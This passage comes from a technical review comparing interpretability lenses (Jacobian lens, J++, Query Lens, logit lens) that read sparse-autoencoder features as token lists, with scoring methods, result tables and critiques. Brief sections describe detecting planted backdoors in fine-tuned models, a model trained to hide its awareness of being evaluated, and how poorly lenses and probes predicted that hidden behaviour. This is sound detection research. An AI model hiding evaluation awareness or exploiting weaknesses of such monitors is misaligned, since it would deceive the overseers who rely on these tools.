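| Final normalisation | Left out of the formula | Applied after the averaged matrix |

The choice of which positions to count could matter most. Suppose a feature at the name "Wagner" raises the logit of "played" by 1 at its own position, and raises "baseball" by 0.1 at each of the next 20 positions. Counting only the feature's own position ranks "played" first, while summing over all positions ranks "baseball" first, with a score of 2 to 1. The difference may be smaller for most features, since Petrowitsch and colleagues cite work by Yan and colleagues in which the lens's effects were concentrated at short distances and on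 few positions. Gurnee and colleagues also tried counting only the current position, and their qualitative results still held.

The code differs slightly from the published formula. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, the code sums the effects on later positions, whereas the formula averages them, and it skips the first 16 positions of each passage because their activations are atypical. If all passages have the same length and the average weights every pair of positions equally, summing instead of averaging multiplies every score by the same number, so the token ranking stays the same. Skipping the early positions could change the ranking.

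Gurnee and colleagues left out the last layer after finding that including it sometimes added noisy tokens to the lists, perhaps because that layer specialises in adjusting the next-token probabilities. A signature computed this way therefore misses the last layer's response to the feature.

For the final normalisation, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, write the learned scale $\gamma$ into the formula. In this report's notation, the score becomes

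$$s = U^\top \operatorname{diag}(\gamma)\, \bar J_l\, v$$

The normalisation also divides by the size of the final stream, which differs between contexts. Averaging the true logit changes would therefore give more weight to contexts with a small final stream than this formula does.

### The saving from one matrix

For one layer of GPT-2 Small, computing every feature's score separately takes 32,768 passes per context. Computing the full Jacobian takes 768 passes, about 43 times fewer, and a single matrix multiplication then gives $\bar J_l v$ for the whole dictionary. For signatures of fewer than 768 features in one layer, running a separate pass for each feature still takes fewer passes.

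The reduction in computation is larger across layers because Gurnee and colleagues compute the matrix with backward passes. Each pass starts from one entry of the final stream, at all positions at once, and produces one row of the matrix for every earlier layer. Summing over target positions therefore adds no passes.

In GPT-2 Small, eleven layers have at least one layer after them, and their SAEs contain 360,448 features in total. The same 768 backward passes serve all of these features, which cuts the number of passes by a factor of about 470 compared with running one per feature. Computation falls by a smaller factor, because separate passes for features in later layers would have fewer layers to cross. If forward and backward passes take the same amount of computation per layer, that factor is 256.

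The default sample of 1,000 passages would still need 768,000 backward passes, but fewer passages may be enough. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens beat both other lenses at recovering unspoken words with only ten passages, and adding more improved it only modestly. That test used whole stream vectors, so ten passages may not give a stable list of 25 tokens for an SAE feature.

### What the lens shows about SAE features

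Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to SAE features. They multiplied each decoder vector by the averaged matrix and the unembedding, then used excess kurtosis to measure how strongly the scores were concentrated on a few tokens. Excess kurtosis subtracts 3 from the kurtosis that Bloom and Lin used, so a normal distribution has a value of 0.

One feature had an excess kurtosis of 20.9, higher than that of 99.9% of the other features, and its top tokens included "limits", "Limit", "lím" and "limit". It fired on phrases such as "strictly positive" and "in the range of 0, 1", where the model was not about to write "limit". The tokens describe the subject of these phrases well, but without a steering test it is unclear whether the feature makes the model write about limits.

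Most features had much flatter scores. For example, a feature for the loop variable in a certain kind of program had an excess kurtosis of 0.3, and its top tokens had no apparent connection with loops. The share of features that scored above a baseline varied by layer and peaked at about 15% of the dictionary.

That figure excludes features that mainly produce the next word, which Gurnee and colleagues identified by checking whether the actual next token was often among a feature's top ten tokens. These features also have concentrated scores, so the share of features with a usable signature could be higher than 15%. Still, the low peak suggests that many features lack a clear list of tokens even when indirect effects are included.

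### Ranking tokens or decomposing the direction

The rows of $U^\top \bar J_l$ are vectors in the residual stream, one for each token. A token's score is the inner product of its row with $v$. The top-ranked tokens often include several spellings of one word, as in the forestry list, because their vectors point in nearly the same direction.

An alternative is to approximate $v$ as a sum of a few token vectors with positive coefficients. The algorithm, gradient pursuit, adds one token vector at a time, choosing the one that best fits the remainder of $v$. Suppose $v = (1, 0.5)$, and the token vectors are $(1, 0)$ for "forest", $(0.96, 0.28)$ for "Forest" and $(0, 1)$ for "river". Their inner products with $v$ are 1, 1.1 and 0.5, so ranking by inner product puts both spellings of "forest" ahead of "river". The decomposition also starts with "Forest", but subtracting its contribution leaves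 $(-0.056, 0.192)$, which fits "river" and points slightly away from "forest", so "river" comes second.

The shorter list has less repetition, but its coefficients measure something different from the inner products. An inner product estimates how much the feature raises a token's logit, while a coefficient is the amount of a token's vector used to approximate $v$. In the example, the feature promotes "forest" twice as strongly as "river", but the decomposition leaves out "forest". The approximation can also miss most of a vector. When Gurnee and colleagues decomposed vectors that represented known concepts into 16 token vectors each, the result accounted for a median of 6% to 7% of the variance.

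*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) applies both methods to directions that are not SAE features. For each of 31 languages, it computes the direction from Qwen3-32B's average state while playing a character to its average state as an ordinary assistant. The first token in the decomposition is "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 languages and "activities", "actions" or "subsidies" in four others. Ranking tokens by inner product puts nouns related to assistance at the top and mostly Chinese literary terms at the bottom.

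The rankings fit what the directions were built to represent, but few people would guess "helpful assistant" from "subsidies" alone. The decompositions also nearly always began with one of the same few words, even though the cosine similarity between the English direction and the others ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two SAE features with similar signatures could likewise have quite different decoder vectors.

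Braun and colleagues got more specific words when they applied the lens to differences between stream vectors from pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differed in one kind of uncertainty but did not name it. The direction for ambiguity promoted "ambiguous" and "ambiguity", the direction for conflicting evidence promoted "controversial" and "contentious", and the direction for missing information promoted "cannot" and "unable". They describe this as a preliminary check, and they tested only four kinds of uncertainty, which is too few to estimate how often the lens gives the right words for a direction.

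### The J++ variant

Averaging over all positions also includes positions where the Jacobian is noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens, which Petrowitsch and colleagues describe and test, tries to reduce this noise. It sorts each layer's stream vectors into eight clusters of similar vectors, averages the Jacobian within each cluster to get $J_{l,i}$, and combines the results:

$$J^{++}_l = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{l,i}\, J_{l,i}$$

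If each weight $w_{l,i}$ were its cluster's share of the positions, this would be the ordinary average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey instead fit the weights so that the lens outputs the unspoken step in a set of practice questions. Clusters that give incoherent lists get small or negative weights. Ayonrinde and Lindsey also change the backward pass to stop noise from building up in the normalisation steps and MLP blocks.

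Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the lenses on versions of Qwen3.5-4B with a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. They found the directions in which fine-tuning had changed the weights most, used each lens to read these directions as tokens, and checked how highly a word naming the behaviour ranked. Such a word ranked higher with the J++-lens than with the logit lens in all 12 settings, and was in the J++-lens's top ten in 11 of them.

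The ordinary Jacobian lens improved the median rank across layers in 10 settings, but it rarely improved the rank after combining all the layers, because it promoted the same unrelated tokens at many layers. Both lenses gave mixed results for directions taken from differences in activations instead of weights.

The fitted weights can be negative, which reverses the sign of a cluster's effects, so a J++ score no longer estimates the average change in a token's logit. The score might be more useful for naming a feature but less useful for predicting what steering with it will do.

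### Predicting behaviour from the readout

A list can contain the right concept without predicting what the model does next. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol "§" in its answer when it recognised that it was being evaluated, and to avoid mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. They then applied the lens to activations from before the symbol appeared, and scored how much probability the lens gave to words about evaluation or deployment.

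None of the 22 ways of scoring the lens consistently beat chance at predicting the symbol. Ten linear probes and a language model trained to answer questions about activations did no better, so the problem isn't specific to the Jacobian lens. All the methods came from the model before its extra training, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

An earlier result from Gurnee and colleagues looked more promising. They scored about 800 positions in test conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 by how strongly the lens promoted "fictional" and "simulation". A position flagged by another interpretability method as showing test awareness outscored an unflagged one 85% of the time. But this measures agreement between two ways of reading activations, while Donnelly and colleagues compared the lens with the model's later behavior.

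Braun and colleagues had more success with a second set of directions, for uncertainty, which they built from the lens's vectors for words of doubt and certainty. Pushing the model along these directions could make it hesitate even on simple questions. A score based on them also beat established methods at predicting which answers were wrong, across three models and four benchmarks. The score multiplies the lens signal by the average uncertainty in the model's token probabilities, so its performance is only partly due to the lens.

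In these studies, researchers read either whole activations or directions they had built around a chosen concept. An SAE's decoder vectors aren't chosen to represent a particular concept, so the results provide little evidence about how often a Jacobian lens signature predicts the effect of steering with a feature.

### Single tokens and a limited range of layers

The lens can only name concepts with tokens in the model's vocabulary. In Gurnee and colleagues' examples, "blackmail" appeared as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot", and a reader had to guess the rest. They built an extension that covers about 12,700 common words, including multi-token words. It averages the model's activations at the end of passages written to lead up to each word. The extension recovered long words about as well as short ones, but it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, because both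 rely on correlation.

The lens also works poorly in early layers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens's lists became meaningful about 38% of the way through the model. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the earlier layers contain little that the model could put into words or whether the averaged matrix fails to capture what is there. From about 92% onward, the lists mostly showed the next token, and in the last few layers all three lenses agreed.

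They did find that the token vectors in early layers lie mostly in a small number of dimensions, which would make signatures repetitive. In the extreme case, the averaged matrix has only one dimension and can be written as $\bar J_l = p\,q^\top$ for two fixed vectors $p$ and $q$. Then

$$U^\top \bar J_l\, v = \langle q, v\rangle\; U^\top p$$

Every feature with a positive $\langle q, v\rangle$ gets the same list of tokens, and every feature with a negative one gets that list in reverse. With a few more dimensions the lists can vary, but the lists for thousands of features still share a small number of themes.

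This is hard to reconcile with feature 4209, for which Query Lens produced a coherent list of forestry words at layer 0 of GPT-2 Small. If the two methods compute nearly the same average, the Jacobian lens should produce a readable list for that feature too. The difference may come from the models, since GPT-2 Small has only twelve layers for a feature's effect to pass through, or from the longer range of positions that the Jacobian lens includes. Some individual SAE features may also be readable in layers where the full activation is not. Computing both signatures for the same early features would help separate these explanations.

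## How the signatures compare in tests

Two experiments can show whether a signature is right. One tests whether the tokens on an input list turn the feature on, and the other tests whether steering with the feature promotes the tokens on an output list. Lee and colleagues ran both experiments on Query Lens, the logit lens, the tuned lens, zero-out and TokenChange. Their comparison does not include the Jacobian lens, which came out later.

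### The models and features

The main tests cover four models with public SAEs for the residual stream:

| Model | Type of SAE | Features per layer | Layers sampled | Features tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Top-K | about 32,000 | all 12 | 1,200 |
| Gemma-3-270M | JumpReLU | about 65,000 | 5, 9, 12 and 15 of 18 | 400 |
| Gemma-3-1B | JumpReLU | about 65,000 | 7, 13, 17 and 22 of 26 | 400 |
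| Qwen-3-1.7B | Top-K | about 32,000 | 8, 13, 18 and 23 of 28 | 400 |

Lee and colleagues drew 100 features at random from each of these layers and computed nine lists of 25 tokens for every feature. The logit lens and Query Lens each give two lists, one from the encoder vector and one from the decoder vector. The tuned lens and zero-out give one list each, and TokenChange gives three, one for each clamp. Only the GPT-2 sample includes the first quarter of the model, where logit lens lists tend to be hardest to read, so the other three samples may make the logit lens look better than it would across the whole model.

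### The input score

The input score is the share of a feature's strongest triggers that appear on a list. For each feature, Lee and colleagues collected at least 20 sentences in which the feature is on and noted the token with the strongest activation in each. If $A$ is the set of those tokens and $T$ is the list, the score is

$$I(T) = \frac{|A \cap T|}{|A|}$$

For GPT-2 and Gemma, the sentences are the top activating examples from Neuronpedia. Neuronpedia doesn't cover the Qwen SAEs, so the Qwen sentences are the 20 contexts that activated each feature most strongly when Qwen was run on about 2.1 million tokens from the Pile. The score therefore mainly concerns strong activations in all four models.

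Suppose a feature fires most strongly on "bank" in 19 sentences and on "the" in the twentieth. The formula as written counts each distinct token once, so a list that includes "bank" but not "the" scores 50%. Counting every sentence separately would give 95%.

### The output score

The output score compares a list with the tokens that steering promotes. Lee and colleagues calculated it as follows:

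1. Run the model on 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and rank the whole vocabulary by how likely each token is to come next.
2. Clamp the feature and rank the vocabulary again. Do this at two strengths, chosen to shift the next-token probabilities by a KL divergence of 0.25 and 0.5.
3. Compute how many percentiles each token gains in the ranking, averaged over the openings and both strengths.
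4. Let $S$ be the 25 tokens with the largest gains.

The score is the share of those tokens on the list:

$$O(T) = \frac{|S \cap T|}{25}$$

Each matching token is therefore worth 4 percentage points.

Using ranks strongly affects which tokens end up in $S$. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so a token that climbs from rank 30,000 to rank 10,000 gains about 40 percentiles, although the model will still almost never output it. Climbing from rank 50 to rank 1 makes a token the model's most likely one but adds only 0.1 percentiles. The set $S$ will therefore mostly contain tokens that started out unlikely, and it can miss the words that appear in steered text.

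A method could predict every logit change exactly and still score below 100%, because the tokens with the largest logit gains need not have the largest rank gains. In the middle of the ranking, where many tokens have similar logits, a small rise in a token's logit can move it past thousands of others.

### Results on the output side

The table gives the average output score in percent with its 95% confidence interval. For TokenChange, it shows the score from the best of the three clamps, which was 1 for GPT-2 Small and 10 for the other models.

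| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-3-270M | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 12.57 ± 0.60 | 6.13 ± 0.98 | 7.84 ± 0.93 | 8.31 ± 0.97 |
| Tuned lens | 12.03 ± 0.60 | 5.38 ± 0.94 | 7.81 ± 0.92 | 8.14 ± 0.97 |
| Zero-out | 5.69 ± 0.56 | 2.75 ± 0.86 | 3.13 ± 0.87 | 6.21 ± 0.94 |
| TokenChange, best clamp | 13.61 ± 0.64 | 9.74 ± 1.06 | 8.37 ± 1.00 | 8.89 ± 0.97 |
| Query Lens | 15.24 ± 0.68 | 10.63 ± 1.03 | 9.26 ± 1.00 | 9.36 ± 0.99 |

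Query Lens scores highest in every column, but the differences are small when counted in tokens. For GPT-2 Small, an average of 3.8 of the 25 Query Lens tokens match the steering result, compared with 3.1 for the logit lens. The averages are 2.7 and 1.5 for Gemma-3-270M, 2.3 and 2.0 for Gemma-3-1B, and 2.3 and 2.1 for Qwen. Including indirect effects thus adds between a quarter of a matching token and about one, depending on the model. All these scores are far above chance, since two random lists of 25 GPT-2 tokens would share 0.01 tokens on average.

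The intervals for Query Lens and the logit lens are clearly separate for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-3-270M but overlap for Gemma-3-1B and Qwen. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, especially because both methods describe the same features. Comparing the two scores feature by feature would be a more sensitive test, but Lee and colleagues report only the separate averages. If the two sets of scores were independent, the gap would be about two standard errors for Gemma-3-1B and one and a half for Qwen.

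TokenChange is harder to beat because it clamps the feature just as the test does. Its interval overlaps with that of Query Lens for every model except GPT-2 Small, where the two nearly touch. These TokenChange scores use the best clamp. For Gemma-3-270M, a clamp of 1 gives 5.87%, which is below the logit lens's score.

TokenChange measures nearly the same thing as the test, so it is surprising that only 3.4 of its 25 tokens match for GPT-2 Small. It differs from the test only in the text (passages from the Pile instead of short openings), the strength of the clamp, and the use of logits instead of ranks. If these differences are enough to change most of the list, a low score is weak evidence that the other 21 tokens on a Query Lens list are wrong. The paper doesn't report how consistent the steering results are, for example between one half of the openings and the other, which would show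 how high a score one could reasonably expect.

The tuned lens scores slightly below the logit lens in all four models, and poor training doesn't seem to be the reason. On whole stream vectors, the tuned lenses in this test had 42% to 79% lower KL divergence from the model's final prediction than the logit lens.

Individual features also differ a lot from these averages. If Lee and colleagues computed the GPT-2 interval across all 1,200 features, the Query Lens score has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, or about three tokens, compared with a mean of 3.8 tokens.

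### Results on the input side

As expected, the encoder vector gives the best list on the input side. The table compares that list with the logit lens list from the same vector and with two lists that describe the output.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-3-270M | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, encoder vector | 7.84 ± 1.05 | 0.71 ± 0.58 | 1.74 ± 1.01 | 1.91 ± 0.90 |
| TokenChange, best clamp | 31.47 ± 2.15 | 10.05 ± 2.63 | 9.31 ± 2.46 | 14.46 ± 2.93 |
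| Query Lens, decoder vector | 26.43 ± 2.01 | 10.27 ± 2.69 | 8.61 ± 2.35 | 11.65 ± 2.58 |
| Query Lens, encoder vector | 39.32 ± 2.21 | 21.82 ± 3.71 | 14.14 ± 2.71 | 21.69 ± 3.48 |

The Query Lens encoder list includes about four in ten of the strongest triggers in GPT-2 Small and one in seven in Gemma-3-1B. These shares are between 5 and 31 times the logit lens score. The encoder list's interval overlaps TokenChange's only in Gemma-3-1B.

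Part of the gap between Query Lens and the logit lens may come from how each represents tokens rather than from the effect of earlier layers. The Query Lens list uses normalised substitution shifts, while the logit lens list uses raw embeddings. Ranking the untransported encoder vector with the normalised matrix would separate the two effects, but Lee and colleagues do not include that version. The output-side comparison doesn't have this problem because both methods use the same unembedding.

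TokenChange measures only outputs, yet it identifies almost a third of the triggers in GPT-2 Small, so many features must promote some of the tokens they respond to. In the reverse comparison, Query Lens encoder lists get output scores of only 0.55% to 1.97%, the lowest of any method on all four models.

The two scores have different scales, which may explain some of this asymmetry. If a feature fires only on "bank", any list containing that token gets an input score of 100%, while a single match adds 4% to the output score. Features with few triggering tokens would also tend to have input scores near 0% or 100%. The GPT-2 interval is consistent with this, since it implies a standard deviation of about 39 points around a mean of 39.

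Query Lens's advantage over the logit lens largely holds across list lengths. Lee and colleagues repeated both tests with 5, 10 and 20 tokens, and the logit lens scored higher only once, by 6.65% to 6.50% on Qwen's output side with five tokens. On the input side, the first five Query Lens tokens account for 68% to 77% of the full score, so a reader who looks only at those five loses fairly little.

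On the output side, it is unclear whether the steering target shrinks along with the list. With a five-token list, Query Lens scores 12.52% for GPT-2 Small. That means about three of the five tokens are correct if the target still has 25 tokens, but fewer than one on average if the target also has five.

### Other dictionaries and transcoders

Lee and colleagues repeated the tests on five more sets of SAEs and on transcoders for three sizes of Qwen-3. The last two columns give input scores, and "best rival" is the highest score from any method other than Query Lens.

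| Dictionary | Output: logit lens | Output: best TokenChange | Output: Query Lens | Input: best rival | Input: Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small SAE, 128,000 features | 11.75 | 13.17 | 14.43 | 22.14 | 32.16 |
| Gemma-3-270M SAE, 16,000 | 5.46 | 9.36 | 10.26 | 7.66 | 17.30 |
| Gemma-3-1B SAE, 16,000 | 9.61 | 9.60 | 10.87 | 13.28 | 14.71 |
| Gemma-3-4B SAE, 16,000 | 6.08 | 6.37 | 6.99 | 11.28 | 14.70 |
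| Gemma-3-4B SAE, 65,000 | 2.81 | 3.24 | 3.53 | 9.31 | 11.14 |
| Qwen-3-0.6B transcoder | 6.14 | 7.90 | 8.06 | 3.65 | 14.54 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B transcoder | 1.77 | 3.12 | 4.58 | 2.85 | 14.55 |
| Qwen-3-4B transcoder | 1.32 | 7.48 | 6.93 | 5.23 | 11.08 |

Query Lens has a higher output score than the logit lens on all twelve dictionaries, including those from the main tests. The intervals are separate on seven of them, but overlap on the SAEs for Gemma-3-1B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen-3-1.7B. The Query Lens interval is entirely above that of the best TokenChange clamp on only two of the twelve. On the Qwen-3-4B transcoder, TokenChange scores higher (7.48% against 6.93%), but the intervals overlap.

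Every method scores low on Gemma-3-4B. At 65,000 features per layer, even Query Lens matches fewer than one of the 25 promoted tokens on average. Of the four models tested with two dictionary sizes, all but Gemma-3-270M had lower Query Lens scores on both the input and output sides with the larger dictionary.

Indirect effects matter most for the larger transcoders. On Qwen-3-4B, the logit lens scores 1.32% and Query Lens scores more than five times as high. A direct reading of those features therefore contains almost none of the tokens that steering promotes.

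Transcoders also separate triggers from outputs much more sharply than SAEs do. Query Lens lists from transcoder decoder vectors contain about 1.4% to 1.5% of the triggers, compared with 11.65% for the Qwen-3-1.7B SAE. This is probably because an SAE feature helps rebuild the vector it responds to, which encourages its encoder and decoder vectors to represent similar things. A transcoder feature responds to an MLP block's input and helps produce the block's output, so describing its triggers and outputs separately matters more than it does for an SAE feature.

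### Readability ratings

The second kind of test concerns whether a list makes sense to a reader. GPT-5-nano, the model that rated the forestry list, rated the lists from the main tests on this scale:

| Rating | Share of tokens that support one theme |
|---|---|
| 9–10 | at least 80% |
| 7–8 | 60–79% |
| 4–6 | 40–59% |
| 2–3 | 20–39% |
| 0–1 | under 20%, or no recognisable theme |

The prompt's instructions were to be strict, to read word fragments as the words they come from, and to count translations of a word as the same theme. The prompt also included three sample lists, rated 9, 6 and 1.

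| Model | Encoder: logit lens | Encoder: Query Lens | Decoder: logit lens | Decoder: Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.03 | 4.02 | 4.87 | 5.95 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 4.00 | 5.44 | 4.10 | 5.34 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 4.00 | 4.86 | 4.58 | 5.30 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 3.47 | 4.76 | 5.06 | 6.96 |

Query Lens lists are rated higher in all eight comparisons, and none of the intervals overlap. This advantage is more consistent than on the output test.

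Seven of the eight Query Lens averages are still between 4 and 6, a range in which roughly half the list is off topic. In a summary for general readers, Lee and colleagues write that features that used to read like gibberish "resolve into single, coherent themes", which describes the best cases well but is too strong for the average feature.

### Coherent lists can be wrong

Because the ratings measure only coherence, a method that returned the forestry words for every feature would get a 9 each time. The results for the four models also suggest that larger gains in coherence don't always come with larger gains in accuracy. On the decoder side, switching from the logit lens to Query Lens raised Qwen's readability by 1.9 points, the largest gain of the four models, but raised its output score by only 1.05 percentage points, the smallest gain. Gemma-3-270M had the largest gain in output score,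 4.5 percentage points, with a readability gain of 1.24 points. Four models are too few to establish a pattern. Comparing ratings and output scores feature by feature would be a better check, but Lee and colleagues do not report that comparison.

The rubric doesn't penalise repetition, so a list of one word in 25 spellings and languages meets the standard for a 10. Some ratings don't follow the rubric. For feature 6126 at layer 4 of the Qwen-3-4B transcoder, the Query Lens input list consists of six digits, six single letters, and other tokens including "moderate", "house", "cos" and "conductor". GPT-5-nano gave it a 9, which requires at least 80% of the tokens to support one specific theme. Another list from the same transcoder got a 7, although it contains fragments such as "olog" and "raph" alongside the Chinese words for love, wall and fire. One model did all the rating, and the paper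 includes no human ratings to show how common such mistakes are. If the mistakes affected all methods equally, they would add noise without favouring Query Lens, but whether they do is also untested.

The printed examples make Query Lens look better than the averages do. For the ten GPT-2 Small decoder features shown in the appendix, the Query Lens lists have an average rating of 9.4 and the logit lens lists have an average of 1.3. Across the whole sample, the averages are 5.95 and 4.87. The Query Lens list has the higher rating in every pair that Lee and colleagues print, for any model. These examples, including feature 4209, show how well the method can work, but they are weak evidence of how it performs on a feature chosen at random.

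### Steering as the standard of truth

The output score treats the result of steering as the correct answer, but *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect of steering can vary across prompts or even oppose the intended direction. The output score averages rank gains over 100 openings. If a feature promotes different groups of tokens after different openings, the averaged target may mix the groups or favour tokens that rise a little after every opening.

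The openings are also deliberately neutral, so many features would normally be off in them. For example, the effect of a feature that responds to computer code is tested after phrases such as "I once heard that". For a rare feature, Query Lens also averages mostly over unrelated text, so agreement between its list and the steering results shows only that the list predicts steering in ordinary prose.

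Choosing the clamp by KL divergence forces every feature to have an effect of the same size. A feature with almost no influence at its usual strength gets a much stronger clamp, and the test produces 25 promoted tokens for it, as it does for any other feature. The output score therefore cannot show whether a feature matters to the model in normal use.

Lee and colleagues also print a few steered sentences, which are easier to judge than ranks. Feature 8824 at layer 2 of GPT-2 Small has "Linux", "FreeBSD" and "cryptographic" on its list. One steered text is about "the crypto game market" and another is about Linux tools. This example is fairly convincing, because neither subject follows from the opening. A feature in Gemma-3-1B is less convincing. Its list includes "students" and "consumers", and the steered texts mention both, but these are common words that the model might have used anyway.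 Lee and colleagues print no unsteered texts beside them for comparison.

### Missing controls

None of the tests includes a random direction as a control. One could replace a feature's decoder vector with a random vector of the same length, compute its Query Lens list, and give that list to the same rater. The later layers may turn almost any vector into recognisable words, so without this baseline it is hard to tell how much of a rating of 5.95 comes from the feature. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues measured a similar baseline for the logit lens and found 16% for random vectors.

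The output score needs a slightly different control: comparing each list with the steering results of another feature from the same layer. Some tokens may rise in rank whenever the model is disturbed, and may also appear on many Query Lens lists because the later layers respond similarly to many directions. These tokens would count as matches even if they had no specific connection to the feature. The printed lists for Gemma-3-270M give some reason for concern, because tokens that combine a closing quotation mark with a dash or other punctuation appear on the output lists of features about gender, San Francisco and hearts.

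The low output scores of the Query Lens encoder lists show that 25 tokens don't match the steering result merely because they are related to a feature's triggers. But those lists come from the embedding side and never pass through the later layers, so they don't test whether the decoder lists share tokens for reasons unrelated to the feature.

Petrowitsch and colleagues' work on backdoors shows how much a control can change the interpretation of a result. For each backdoored model, they trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger first or second in some of the backdoored models, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the control, which had no backdoor. The high rank therefore showed only that the model had learned to recognise the phrase during training, not that the phrase activated a backdoor.

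Their comparison of lenses is the closest outside test of indirect effects where the right answer is known, though it applied the Jacobian lens to differences between weights rather than Query Lens to SAE features. The Jacobian lens did not always help when the logit lens already ranked the right word at the top. Query Lens itself seems to have no independent replication or published critique so far. Lee and colleagues presented it at ICML 2026 and have announced a public code repository.

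## How the effect varies with depth, context and the layer that reads it

A feature's effect passes through later blocks that respond differently to different texts, but a token signature treats that effect as fixed. Features in early layers have many more of these blocks ahead of them. In an appendix, Lee and colleagues measured how much depth and context matter for one model, and their results suggest that the full Query Lens calculation is the wrong choice at some layers.

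### Three ways to carry a feature forward

They took 100 features from each of four layers of Gemma-3-1B, using the SAE with 16,000 features per layer, and computed three output signatures for each feature. Besides the logit lens and full Query Lens, they tested the shorter, first-order version, which keeps only the direct path and the paths through a single later block:

$$s = U^\top\left[I + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L}\big(J^k_A + J^k_M\big)\right] v$$

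Layer 7 has 18 layers after it, so the first-order version keeps 37 of about 69 billion paths. Layer 22 has three layers after it, so the first-order version keeps 7 of 64. The table gives average output scores as fractions, followed by a measure of how much the result varies with the text.

| Layer | Logit lens | First-order | Full | Best list for each feature | Relative variance, first-order | Relative variance, full |
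|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.010 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.059 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| 13 | 0.038 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.093 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 17 | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.161 | 0.206 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| 22 | 0.183 | 0.176 | 0.156 | 0.213 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

At layer 7, full Query Lens scores more than four times as high as the logit lens, but its list is still poor, with about 1.2 of the 25 tokens matching the steering result. At layer 22, it scores 15% lower than the logit lens, with 3.9 matching tokens compared with 4.6.

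The figures have no margins of error. For all 400 features together, the margin on the full score was 1.15 percentage points, which suggests a margin of about 2.3 points for 100 features. The gap at layer 22 is 2.7 points. All three methods describe the same features, so the uncertainty in the gap is probably smaller than the separate margins suggest, but the result still needs to be repeated on other models.

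The first-order version does at least as well as full Query Lens at every layer. Averaged over the four layers, it scores 11.7%, compared with 10.9% for the full version and 9.6% for the logit lens, so including the billions of longer paths doesn't improve the average score in this model. Lee and colleagues call the first-order version a reasonable default, although their main tests use the full one.

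The "best list" column uses whichever of the three lists scored highest for each feature. Its score is 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points above that of the best single method at each layer, or about 0.3 to 0.8 of a token. Nobody could choose this way in practice, because it requires the steering result that the list is meant to predict. Taking the highest of three scores also favors lists that match by chance. The gain is therefore an upper limit on what a rule for choosing among these three methods could add.

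### How much the result depends on the text

Lee and colleagues attribute the poor result near the output to variance between contexts. Let $g$ be the vector that a feature's decoder vector becomes at the end of the model in one context, before the unembedding, and let $\bar g$ be the average of $g$ over contexts. The relative variance is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|g - \bar g\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|g\|^2}$$

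The score is 0 if every context gives the same vector and 1 if the vectors average to zero. The logit lens always scores 0 because its vector is $v$ in every context.

If all the vectors have the same length, 1 minus the relative variance is the average cosine similarity between the vectors from two independently chosen contexts. For the full calculation, this similarity is about 0.11 at layer 7 and 0.80 at layer 22. The first-order figures are 0.68 and 0.87. An early feature thus seems to have very different full effects in different texts.

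Lee and colleagues argue that indirect effects improve a signature only when the information they add outweighs the added variance. Even a highly variable indirect effect is worth including far from the output, where the direct path carries very little information, but there is less to gain near the output, where the direct path already carries most of the information.

This explanation fits the table, but the variance can't hurt simply by making the average imprecise. The average covers 1,024 passages. Even if each passage counted as only one independent sample, the typical error in the average vector at layer 22 would be

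$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20/0.80}{1024}} \approx 0.016$$

or 1.6% of its length. A systematic difference seems more likely. The derivatives come from passages in the Pile, while the steering test uses short neutral openings, and a feature's average effect may differ between the two. The last layer is another suspect, since Gurnee and colleagues found that it sometimes added noisy tokens to Jacobian lens lists. It contains two of the six blocks after layer 22. Repeating the comparison without it would show how much of the loss it causes.

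### Checking the variance formula

Lee and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that the full calculation always varies more than the first-order one. They replace the Jacobians of $L$ later blocks with independent random numbers $J_k$, each with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The full calculation then becomes a product and the first-order version becomes a sum. With $\alpha = (1+\mu)^2$, the ratio of their variances is

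$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}\left[\prod_k (1+J_k)\right]}{\operatorname{Var}\left[1+\sum_k J_k\right]} = \frac{(\alpha+\sigma^2)^L - \alpha^L}{L\sigma^2}$$

The numerator follows from the independence of the factors. Each factor has a mean square of $\alpha + \sigma^2$ and a squared mean of $\alpha$, so the product has a mean square of $(\alpha+\sigma^2)^L$ and a squared mean of $\alpha^L$.

The formula is correct, but Lee and colleagues claim that the ratio exceeds 1 whenever there are at least two blocks and $\sigma^2$ is positive, and that it grows with $L$. This holds if $\mu$ is zero or positive. It can fail if $\mu$ is negative. For two blocks, the ratio simplifies to

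$$(1+\mu)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

With $\mu = -0.2$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the ratio is $0.64 + 0.05 = 0.69$, so the product varies less than the sum. With ten blocks and the same values, it falls to 0.04.

An extra term can reduce the total variance. For two blocks, the product contains one term that the sum lacks, $J_1J_2$. When $\mu$ is negative, this term tends to be low when $J_1 + J_2$ is high, so it can cancel more variance than it adds.

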